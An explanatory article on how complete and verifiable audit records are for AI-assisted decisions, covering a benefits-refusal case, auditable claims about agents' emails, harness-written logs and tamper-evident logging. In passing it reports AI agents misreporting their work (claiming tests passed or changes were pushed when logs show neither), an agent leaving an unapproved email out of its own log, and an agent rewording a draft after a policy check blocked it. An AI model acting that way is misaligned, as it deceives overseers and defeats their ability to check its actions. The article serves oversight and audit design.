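# Completeness and verifiability of audit records for AI-assisted decisions

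## What an audit record is and what AI changes

An audit record is information kept about a decision or action so that someone who was not present can check it later. For example, banks record payments, hospitals record who opened a patient's file, and shops record sales. One record usually describes one event, and MITRE's *Terminology*, a list of logging terms from a US research organisation, treats "audit record" and "log entry" as synonyms. The records form an audit trail, or log, when arranged in time order.

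There is less agreement on how much a log should hold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions of *audit trail* in its glossary of security terms. The least demanding is a record of who used a system and what they did there. A more demanding one is a record detailed enough to reconstruct and examine the whole sequence of activities around an operation, from its beginning to its result. Most systems can meet the first definition, but people need the second kind of record when a decision is in dispute.

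The organisation that runs an AI system is its operator, and it usually keeps the system's records too. An auditor checks claims about the system against evidence, and may be an accounting firm, a regulator or a colleague from another department. Some AI systems are agents, which use tools to take actions such as sending email or changing files. The model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the tool calls specified in that text, returns the results to the model and usually writes the log.

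Discussions of logs often involve two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) describes using hashes to detect whether a message has changed since its fingerprint was taken. A digital signature, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, assures a reader that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. Both tools protect existing data, but they can't show whether the data were true to begin with or whether anything was left out.

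### Occurrence, completeness and integrity

Accountants have long worked with records that the audited party writes about itself. They break the claim that the accounts are right into smaller assertions and test those. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sorts these assertions into five groups in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Two of them apply to any record of events. Occurrence means that every recorded event happened. Completeness means that every event that belongs in the record is there. For decisions, it makes sense to also require the details needed to judge each one.

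Tests for occurrence and completeness run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for the delivery note or bank payment behind it. To test completeness, the auditor has to start outside the books, for instance with a customer's confirmation, and look for the matching entry. Reading the books more carefully won't reveal a missing sale, because it has no entry there. This is one reason auditors care about where evidence comes from. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and an auditor who relies on the company's own information should test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them.

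Integrity also matters for records kept on computers. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows occurrence and completeness from auditing and treats integrity as a separate property, since an unaltered log can still be missing events. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a decision record must preserve, relies on the same distinction.

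A shop's till roll shows how the three come apart. James Ritty invented the cash register in 1879 to stop the staff of his saloon from pilfering, and advertisements called an early model the "Incorruptible Cashier". Suppose that a shop makes three cash sales in a morning, for £4, £12 and £30. Its owner can spoil the roll in different ways:

| What the owner does | Occurrence | Completeness | Integrity |
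|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the £12 and never rings it up | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Rings up £20 for a sale that nobody made | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Changes the £30 to £10 that evening | Holds | Holds | Fails |

After the evening's change, the roll still has a line for every sale and no lines for sales that didn't happen, but one amount is false. A breach of integrity can also make a record more accurate, as when a clerk quietly overwrites a mistyped £300 with the correct £30. But a later reader cannot tell this correction from a fraud.

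Tax authorities are familiar with both missing and altered sales. *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) describes cases from member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An Australian restaurant left out sales by closing its registers at a certain point in the evening, and its owners received amended assessments for AUD 8.4 million in tax and penalties. A program from the Swedish restaurant trade replaced expensive dishes with cheap ones after the sale, which left no gap in the transaction numbers. Other programs deleted sales and renumbered the rest, so an unbroken sequence of numbers is weak evidence that no sales were removed or changed. The OECD found no evidence of businesses using such tools to inflate their sales with invented ones, though it warned that money launderers might.

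Electronic tills have the same problem. *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2026), a June consultation by the UK tax authority, HMRC, describes a business whose till software could swap high-value items for cheaper ones in bulk, after which the audit trail reports showed the lower amounts. HMRC's August factsheet, *Electronic sales suppression* (2026), warns that after such changes a firm's records "appear to be correct and complete". The consultation proposes that tills sign each transaction and link it to the one before, so that a later change would break the chain. That would help detect swapped items, but would not by itself reveal cash sales that never go through the till. Finding those requires a check from outside the system. Inspectors in Slovenia, for example, visited shops at the end of the trading day and found three times the sales of other days in the systems.

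### A caseworker, a score and a refusal

A hypothetical case shows how the same questions arise when a person decides with the help of AI. Someone claims housing support from a public agency, and a model gives the claim a risk score of 0.81. The agency's software refers every claim above 0.80 to a caseworker, so at 10:14 this one appears on a caseworker's screen with a language model's short summary of the file. The summary mentions a £2,400 payment into the claimant's account but omits a letter on file explaining that the payment was a relative returning a loan. The caseworker reads the summary and refuses the claim at 10:16. The claimant appeals, and a reviewer who was not present for the decision opens the log.

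An ordinary log would serve the reviewer well up to a point. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, an online copy of a NIST requirement for audit records, asks for the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the identity of those involved. For this claim the agency would have something like:

- the caseworker's user name and the claim number
- the times, 10:14 and 10:16
- the score, 0.81, and the threshold, 0.80
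- the outcome, "refused"

All of this may be accurate and unaltered, but it doesn't show the reviewer what was on the screen, such as whether the letter was one click away or five, whether the score appeared as a bare number or in a red box, and how the summary was worded. Software could have saved these details, but an ordinary log does not. It is harder to establish what the caseworker read. A refusal two minutes after the file was opened suggests that the caseworker did not read all of it, but a log of open windows does not record attention, and the caseworker may have studied the file the day before. What the caseworker thought before the score appeared is the hardest to establish. No software can recover that afterwards, so the agency would have had to ask for the caseworker's view before showing the score.

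The gap matters because very different decisions would leave the same entry. One caseworker might read everything, find the letter unconvincing, and open the screen only to enter the refusal. Another might see the score of 0.81 and refuse the claim because of it. In both cases the log holds a user name, a time, a score and a refusal, but the claimant's appeal may depend on how the caseworker reached the decision.

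TechTarget, a trade publication on business software, similarly distinguishes an audit trail from what it calls a decision trail. It says an ordinary audit trail can show that an approval took place. A decision trail would also record what evidence was available, what the AI summarised or ranked, what the reviewer saw, and what they accepted, edited or rejected. The argument is based on recruitment, where software may now conduct the interview, write the summary and score the candidate before a manager makes the final decision. It is a journalist's analysis and does not count how many firms keep such trails, but the distinction closely fits the benefits case.

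### What AI changes

Officials relied on other people's work long before language models. A caseworker might have refused the same claim based on a colleague's memo, but the memo would have stayed in the file under the colleague's name, and the reviewer could have asked the colleague why it left out the letter. A generated summary may be gone once the screen closes, and it has no author who can answer for it. A model and a person both contributed to the refusal, but the log attributes it only to the person.

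*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes the same difficulty in medicine. In its hypothetical health system, an AI assistant drafts visit notes and clinicians remain responsible for checking them. Months later, the patient safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, the office would need to know how often clinicians accepted its drafts with minimal edits. The finished notes do not contain that information, because a note looks the same whether or not the doctor examined the draft before approving it.

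The agency usually can't rely on generating the summary again to fill its gap. Language models commonly choose each word partly by chance, and engineers adjust settings that control how varied the answers are. A second run on the same file may therefore produce a different summary, perhaps one that mentions the letter. For the reviewer to know what the caseworker read, the agency has to keep the original summary.

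The model may also have changed in the meantime. Ojewale and colleagues point out that vendors may keep patching and retraining a model after an organisation deploys it, and that when something goes wrong the organisation often cannot reconstruct which version was live. The information tends to be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They illustrate this problem with scenarios but do not measure how common it is. In the benefits case, the score cleared the threshold by only 0.01. If an update had moved it to 0.79, no caseworker would have received the claim through this route. If the log holds the score but not the model's version, the reviewer cannot tell which model produced it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want a language model's audit trail to go beyond individual outputs and link each technical change to the people who approved it and any conditions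 they set.

Agents worsen an old bookkeeping problem, in which whoever does the work also keeps the record of it. If the agency let an agent gather the documents and send the refusal letter, the harness would both carry out those steps and write the account of them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for building or running agents and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software. The other three kept an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits, but the software wrote that log too. A language model carried out the examination and had to quote the file and line of source code for every verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the work and also found no framework with an independently checkable record.

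A record of this kind can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. In one run that Dai and colleagues describe, the model sent three calls in a single reply. The harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for one call, and saved a record in which every line was true but both the reply and the rejection were missing. The researchers noticed the gap only because they had kept a second record outside the harness. They found rejected replies missing in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one vendor's model. Overall, 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would have misled a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's. A reader who has only the record cannot tell whether it is misleading.

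Approvals raise the same difficulty. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has none for that email. The only record of approval therefore comes from the agent's side. Whether the records support the firm's statement depends on what the firm meant by "approves" and whose records count, and Zhao argues that the parties must settle both before anyone looks at the evidence. Legal duties to log events, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, do not specify which records would decide a particular claim.

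The reviewer of the refused housing claim, like anyone checking a decision that a person and a machine made together, therefore has three questions. What would a complete record of the decision contain? How much of that record can someone who was not there verify, and against what? What do operators and auditors record and check in practice?

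## What it means for a record to be complete

No list of fields is complete for every question, so anyone who calls a record complete has to state which questions it is complete for. The agency's log of the refused housing claim shows which caseworker refused the claim and when, but not whether the caseworker saw the relative's letter. The agency could start saving everything on the screen, but a reviewer would still need records of other people's claims to check whether the model gives higher scores to claimants from one part of the city.

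Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2016), in *Correct Audit Logging*, build this into their definition. They start from a logging specification, which states what information a program's log should hold. Let τ be everything the program did in one run, LS(τ) the information that the specification demands for that run, and L the information in the log. Then:

- the log is complete if LS(τ) ≤ L
- the log is sound if L ≤ LS(τ)

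Here X ≤ Y means that Y holds at least as much information as X. One example comes from hospitals where a doctor can override the limits on access to patient files in an emergency. Staff call this "breaking the glass". The specification requires an entry for every patient file read after such an override, identifying the person who made the override. A log that meets this specification can show who read a leaked file under emergency access. If the leak came from someone with ordinary access, the log does not help identify them, although it is still complete by the definition.

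A record can have many fields and still lack essential ones. *Analysis of the quality of hospital information systems audit trails* examined seven hospital audit trails collected from 2011. Each had between 13 and 69 fields, but only three trails had all four fields that the researchers considered essential.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a result about such gaps for rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs the user's prior approval. Checking each rule requires certain fields in the record. If one of them is missing from every step that could have supplied it, nobody can decide from the record whether the agent followed the rule. For example, nobody can use a log with no approval field to check whether the user approved a tool call, however many calls the log contains.

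### Auditable claims and their three verdicts

Zhao moves from single actions to claims about many actions. A claim about an AI agent is auditable, in this definition, when it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the required records, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes what evidence leads to what verdict

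The claim "Our agent is safe" cannot be verified, whatever the log contains, because it specifies none of these. Zhao adapts the definition from assurance work, in which an accountant checks a statement against agreed criteria. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work, the accountant must ask before taking the job whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence is obtainable.

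An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope meets a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a permission that nobody gave, the record that should hold the permission must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions meet the policy. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

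The third verdict predates AI agents: Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each basic statement about a log as true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as the log allows and returns the rest for checking when more information arrives. For example, a policy might let a hospital send a patient's health information only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or with the patient's earlier consent. A program can look up the consent and the recipient's role, but a person has to judge whether the stated purpose counts as treatment. Garg, Jia and Datta estimated how much a program could settle in the 84 clauses on sending information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It could settle every basic statement in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. A claim can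 therefore stay open because a record is missing or because the policy calls for human judgement, and better logging helps only with missing records.

### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the definition to the constructed case of the firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent may read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents from it. Three systems keep records:

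- The agent writes its own log.
- An authorisation server issues permissions, called grants, and logs each one. The firm's identity team supplies this log.
- A mail gateway handles every external email, logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment. The IT team supplies this log.

In auditable form, the firm's statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email is sent. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

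This claim is much narrower because it leaves out emails without attachments. The agent could paste a confidential paragraph into the body of such an email without breaking P-7. Under the definition, a firm could still prove the narrow claim and advertise the broad one, so a reader of the verdict has to compare the two.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows the agent to email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

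In State B, the auditor has all three logs, and their entries for one email match. The authorisation server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, the agent's log lists that grant at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash are the same in all three logs. This email met P-7, but the auditor still needs a match for every other delivery to verify the claim about March.

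State C concerns the email whose only sign of approval is a confirmation in the agent's chat interface. The agent sent it to a press address on 6 March, and the gateway logged the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering the email. P-7 requires a grant, so this one email contradicts the whole claim. The user may well have meant to send the email, though, and the records do not establish who is legally responsible for it.

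In state D, the agent's log again names no grant for an email, but the verdict differs because the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed that the surviving records don't show, so the auditor cannot report a violation. The verdict for this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the email gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no grant for the fourth email, but P-7 applies only if the agent sent it. Whether the email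 complied with P-7 is therefore undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

Only the email to the press address contradicts the claim. Without that email, the claim would still be unsupported until the auditor had matched every March delivery in the gateway's log to a valid grant.

### The same records in different worlds

The fourth email points to a general limit, which Zhao proves for a simplified model. The proof concerns sound rules, meaning rules that return "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. It takes four steps:

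1. Imagine two histories of the same month. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves *c* out of its log.
2. The agent's log is identical in both histories: it lists *a* and *b*.
3. A rule that reads only this log receives the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it. A sound rule can only return "undecidable".

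A log kept by a gateway outside the agent's control distinguishes the two histories, because *c* appears in only one of them. The gateway's entry shows that the agent sent *c*. If the log of grants is complete and contains none for *c*, the two logs together show the violation.

Contradicting the claim that all of an agent's March emails were compliant takes much less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can contradict it with one authenticated email and a complete log of grants showing that no grant covered that email. This works even if every other record from the month is missing, because those records could not make the email compliant. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have looked different if any violation had taken place. A thousand compliant emails in the agent's own log are not enough, because the log would look the same if the agent had left out a noncompliant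 one.

The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's side records that a person approved an email, all the records could be the same even if nobody approved it. The independent record must also show what the person approved. An entry saying only that a user approved "an email" could be the same whether the user saw the press address or a colleague's.

Signatures and hash chains do not reveal an action that was never logged. In both histories the agent's team signs *a* and *b*, and the chain runs from *a* to *b* without a break because email *c* never entered it. Lodging a checkpoint of the log with an outside party helps only against later changes, since the checkpoint covers only the entries the team submitted. Zhao cites a test by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and inventions, while a log kept outside the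 harness caught all 28.

Numbering can expose an omission if someone other than the party being recorded assigns the numbers. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording what agents do. Separate programs watch the channels through which an agent calls tools or sends messages, and number every event on each channel, so removing an event leaves a gap in the numbers. The shops that deleted sales and renumbered the rest could hide their gaps because they controlled the numbering. The guarantee covers only the watched channels, so the design has to assume that nothing important happens elsewhere.

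### What the proof assumes

Zhao's model makes three strong assumptions about the independent writer: it accurately records whatever passes through it, the audited party cannot alter those records, and an approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. If the gateway sometimes drops entries, or if the agent can send email without going through it, an auditor may declare a false claim supported. If the log of grants has an unnoticed gap, the auditor cannot tell a lost grant from one that was never given and may accuse a compliant firm. If colleagues share passwords, a logged approval does not establish who gave it.

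Independence is also a matter of degree. In the email case, all three logs belong to the same firm, and the gateway and server are independent only in that other teams run them. This may be enough if the concern is a careless agent team. An auditor who suspects the firm's management would want a log kept by someone outside the firm, such as the recipient's mail provider.

In this model, the audited party may leave out an action but never records one it did not take. This is plausible for a harness that logs each tool call as it carries it out, but it is a poor assumption about the reports that agents write on their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests passed after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log has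 no such command. An auditor who treated these reports as records would count events that never happened. If the audited party can invent entries, an entry in its log no longer proves that an action took place, so even establishing a contradiction requires an outside record of the action.

The verdicts are also stricter than those of ordinary auditing. Zhao leaves aside sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). One violation among ten thousand emails makes a claim about "every" email false, just as five thousand would. A firm that expects occasional errors could instead claim that at least 99% of its emails comply, but testing that claim would require a different decision rule.

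### "A person reviews every refusal"

Public bodies make claims like the firm's. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, there is "always a human intervention and decision". *WISeR payment methodology*, from the agency that runs US Medicare (CMS), requires an appropriately licensed clinician to carry out a medical review before approval for treatment is refused. The Medicare rule is closer to being auditable because it specifies who must do the review, but an auditor would still need to know what counts as a review and which records would show that one took place.

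Suppose that the housing agency states that "a person reviews every refusal". An auditable version might look like this:

| Element | What the statement gives | Auditable version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The word "reviews" | Rule R-1, version 2: before a refusal letter goes out, a signed-in caseworker opens every document on the file and enters a reason |
| Actions and period | "Every refusal", without dates | Every refusal of housing support that the agency issued from 1 to 31 March, whether or not the model flagged the claim |
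| Records and writers | None | Decision log and document log, both from systems that the IT department runs; list of refusal letters from the outside company that posts them |
| Decision rule | None | Contradicted if a posted refusal has no caseworker's decision and reason in a complete decision log, or if a complete document log shows an unopened document; supported if the posting list covers all refusals and each one meets R-1; otherwise undecidable |

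The benefits team, whose work is under review, writes none of these records. The posting list matters most for completeness, because it would include a refusal that the software issued without a caseworker's involvement. It would miss refusals given by telephone, so the agency would have to rule those out or find another record of them.

The document log now settles whether the 10:16 refusal fits the agency's claim. If the log is complete and shows that nobody opened the relative's letter before the refusal went out, this single case contradicts the claim. If the caseworker opened every document and entered a reason, the refusal meets R-1, even if the caseworker read none of them. This is because the rewritten claim replaces "reviews" with "opens and gives a reason", which a log can show. Even a complete set of records cannot show what the caseworker understood, as Zhao notes of the approver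 in the email case.

### The people whom the model never flagged

R-1 covers only refusals. At the housing agency, a claim with a score of 0.80 or less does not reach a caseworker by this route, so there is no human decision to review. An audit that starts from the caseworkers' decisions includes only people the model has already selected, and lacks the full set of cases to compare them with.

Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims, the model flags 1,000, and caseworkers correctly refuse 300 of those. The decision log would show a refusal rate of 30%, but however carefully the agency logged the 1,000 reviews, it could not tell from them whether the model selects better than chance or how many ineligible claims it missed. To find out, the agency could have caseworkers check 500 claims drawn at random from all 10,000. If they find 50 ineligible, the overall rate is about 10%, so flagged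 claims are about three times as likely to be ineligible as claims drawn at random. But 10% of 10,000 is about 1,000 ineligible claims, so the model would have missed roughly 700 of them.

DWP made such a comparison for advances in 2024/25 and reported that its model was around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. As in the example, this ratio does not show how much fraud the model misses. DWP refers requests that the model rates as high risk to an employee, and it also has other fraud controls. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, published by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. The group obtained internal DWP analyses that found disparities by age, among other characteristics, in this model and several pilot tools. To test for such disparities,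 an analyst has to know who was not flagged as well as who was.

Some auditors check their list of eligible cases before they report a rate. *Electronic patient blood management monitoring using routine health record data* describes a hospital audit of how often eligible patients received tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. The researchers first compared their list of eligible operations with reference data. They also compared two electronic sources on who had received the drug, the surgical checklist and the prescribing system. Most disagreements came from established differences in working practice, including that some specialties still used handwritten anaesthetic charts. Checking these cases by hand changed the overall rate by less than one percentage point.

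### Records of a run and of a model's history

Zhao's definition extends *Auditable Agents*, a framework for judging whether an auditor could reach a defensible verdict on a single run of an agent. Nian and colleagues require the record to show what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They use two measures to assess how well the record shows what happened. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log preserves for those actions.

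A log can have high coverage but low fidelity, or the reverse. If an agent takes ten relevant actions and the log includes all ten but only one of the five necessary fields for each, coverage is 1 and fidelity is 0.2. If the log includes every necessary field for four of the actions and omits the other six, coverage is 0.4 and fidelity is 1. A log can also lack context. It may record that an agent queried customer records and sent an email, but not that a policy check blocked the first draft and that the agent reworded it and tried again.

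The coverage rate divides by the number of relevant actions that took place, which an auditor who has only the log does not know. Researchers can calculate the rate in an experiment because they know what the agent did. In a dispute, the auditor has to estimate it using a record that the agent did not write, which is why Zhao makes such a record a condition of support.

Nian and colleagues also tested whether keeping good records is practical. Their tool Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against policy and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. It recorded who carried out each action, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it. The evidence is limited because the group tested its own tools and has not yet audited a deployed system from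 start to finish.

The framework of Ojewale and colleagues covers a longer period and a different set of events. Their audit trail covers a model's history from its training data through adaptation and deployment to monitoring. It records technical events, such as the start of a training run or a change in settings, and three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, in which someone vouches for a fact such as a licence. Shared identifiers link the entries. For the housing claim, such a trail could show which version of the model was live at 10:14, but not which documents the caseworker opened. Nian and colleagues similarly criticise the trail for covering the life of the model but leaving out the tool calls, retries and delegations of an agent's run.

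Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who has verified the trail's hash chain knows the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". That check establishes integrity rather than completeness, since an approval that nobody entered is missing from both the timeline and the log. They also suggest that high-risk systems could require an approval entry before any deployment entry. This would be a good policy because an auditor could check the log against it, but the auditor would need another source, such as a cloud provider's bills, to find deployments that nobody logged.

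### The case for logging everything

There is a good argument that the agency should skip all this planning, record everything, and let later reviewers pick out what they need. Nobody can foresee every question, and reviewers cannot recover a field that nobody saved and that left no other trace. The hospital rule on emergency access follows the same reasoning within a limited scope. Since nobody knows in advance whose information will leak, the hospital logs every file that staff read after an override and chooses later which patient to look up.

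In practice, a log of "everything" includes only what the software can detect. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* reviews research that relied on hospital logs. Researchers noted in 22 of the reviewed articles that the logs miss clinical work outside the record system, and in 13 that the logs may lack the detail to follow complex work. More logging by the same writer does not solve the problem of omitted events either, because the proof about identical records holds for a log of any size.

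Large logs also have drawbacks. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues warn that logging too much produces "write only" logs that nobody can usefully read. Recordings of the caseworkers' screens would also capture claimants' bank details and every pause in the caseworkers' day. Ojewale and colleagues favour keeping metadata rather than raw text, and warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each group a different view of the record. An auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while an affected person would see only the action that concerned them, the stated basis for it, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and hashed summaries, but acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit.

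The agency should start from the assertions it expects to defend and save the fields needed to support them. It should also save details that are easy to keep but impossible to recover later, such as the model's version and the exact text of the summary. The outside list of refusals needs only a claim number and a posting date for each entry, which is enough to reveal a refusal missing from the agency's own log.

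## How records are protected against later changes

Suppose the housing agency's log holds everything a reviewer needs to judge the refused claim, including the exact text of the summary. Once the claimant appeals, someone at the agency may want to change the log, perhaps by adding a mention of the relative's letter to the summary or by deleting the refusal. Most protections make the log tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect such changes afterwards, but they do not stop a person who controls the computer from making them.

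### Hash chains

A hash chain links each entry to the one before. If r_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end, then:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, and the software stores each h_i beside its entry. The table shows a four-entry log of the housing claim, with made-up two-character hashes (real ones are much longer). The last column shows the hashes an auditor would compute after someone rewrote the summary in entry 2.

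| Entry | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 10:14, claim opened, score 0.81 | 5a | 5a |
| 2. 10:14, summary displayed | c3 | 91 |
| 3. 10:16, claim refused | 0e | 7d |
| 4. 10:20, letter sent to the printer | b8 | 26 |

The edit changes the hash of entry 2 from c3 to 91. Entry 3 is unchanged, but its hash was computed from c3, so it no longer matches either, and neither does the hash of entry 4. The auditor can find where the log was altered by looking for the first mismatch.

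To hide the edit, the person who made it can overwrite c3 with 91, then 0e with 7d, then b8 with 26. All four hashes now match, and an auditor who has only the log will find nothing wrong. This requires no secret, because the hash function is public. Nakrani (2026) measured about 39 microseconds per entry when recording a chain of 100,000 entries in *AuditWeave*, a software library for logging AI-assisted work. At that speed, someone could rebuild the whole chain in about four seconds.

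Nakrani made 2,000 random changes to logs without recomputing the later hashes, and the hash-chain library detected every one. The changes were divided equally between edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the chain, and that only a hash kept elsewhere would expose this.

Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. If someone deletes entries 3 and 4, the hashes 5a and c3 are still correct, and the log describes a claim that a caseworker opened and never decided. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (2008), and note that an intruder has a particular reason to attempt it, since the latest entries record the break-in. An auditor can detect the cut only by knowing from another source where the log should end.

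### Merkle trees

A hash chain is also slow to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to a log with a given final hash, an auditor has to work through every entry after it. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only a few hashes to confirm this. The software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry.

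A log of 1,024 entries has ten levels of pairing, because 2^10 = 1,024. Suppose that the refusal is the first entry and that the reviewer already holds the root. The agency supplies the entry and ten hashes, and the reviewer proceeds as follows:

1. Hash the refusal.
2. Join the result to the hash of entry 2 and hash the pair. This gives the hash covering entries 1 and 2.
3. Join that to the hash covering entries 3 and 4, which gives the hash covering entries 1 to 4.
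4. Continue with the hashes covering entries 5 to 8, 9 to 16 and so on. The tenth covers entries 513 to 1,024.
5. Compare the result with the root.

If the two match, the refusal is in the log. The reviewer has used ten 32-byte hashes (320 bytes) and has not seen any other claimant's entry. Doubling the log to 2,048 entries would add only one hash to the proof.

The larger the log, the more data a tree saves compared with a hash chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, and took 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

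An auditor can use a hash tree to check that new entries were added to a log without changing the old ones. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example of this check, called a consistency proof. A log has grown from four entries to seven. The auditor has kept the old root hash, and the log's operator supplies one hash covering the three new entries. If hashing the two together gives the new root hash, the first four entries are unchanged. Proofs for other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the auditor never has to reread the old entries.

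A hash tree, like a hash chain, gives little protection if the agency holds the only copy of the root, because whoever edits an entry can also recompute the root.

### Signatures and disappearing keys

If the agency signs each root or final hash, it can't easily disown that version of the log later. But it can still rewrite the log and sign the new version. An intruder who takes over the logging computer may find the signing key there and do the same.

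*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addresses the problem of an intruder altering the log, using a method set out in their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. For each new entry, the logging computer uses the key to compute an authentication code over the latest link of the hash chain. It then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key.

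An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Nobody can feasibly run a hash backwards, so the intruder cannot produce valid codes for the first hundred entries. The trusted computer still has the original key and can derive all the others to check the log. Entries written after the break-in have no such protection, since the intruder now controls the computer writing them. Schneier and Kelsey note that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout.

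Their method adds a special closing entry so that nobody can shorten a finished log unnoticed. Ma and Tsudik showed that an intruder could still cut entries from the end of a log in use. They proposed merging the entries' codes into one running code and erasing the individual ones, so that an intruder who cuts off the last entries has no valid code for the shorter log. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that keeps some earlier codes to help an auditor find where a log changed. Nitro encrypts these codes so that an intruder cannot restore an old one after cutting the log back.

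All of these methods work only if the computer erases its old keys. It is reasonable to assume this when the threat is an outside intruder, but an agency that kept a copy of the first key could forge its whole log. If the auditor doesn't trust the agency, some of the evidence has to be outside the agency's control.

### Trusted timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how to show when a digital file was made, given that editing it leaves no physical trace. In their basic scheme, a customer sends the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the document and doesn't need to keep a copy of anything.

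A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates together. Each certificate includes data from the previous request, and the service tells each customer who made the next one. A challenger who doubts a date can ask the next customer for their certificate, which should contain the hash of the disputed document. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert its hash into certificates that other people already hold. The remaining way to cheat is to prepare a false chain of certificates so long that the challenger gives up checking it.

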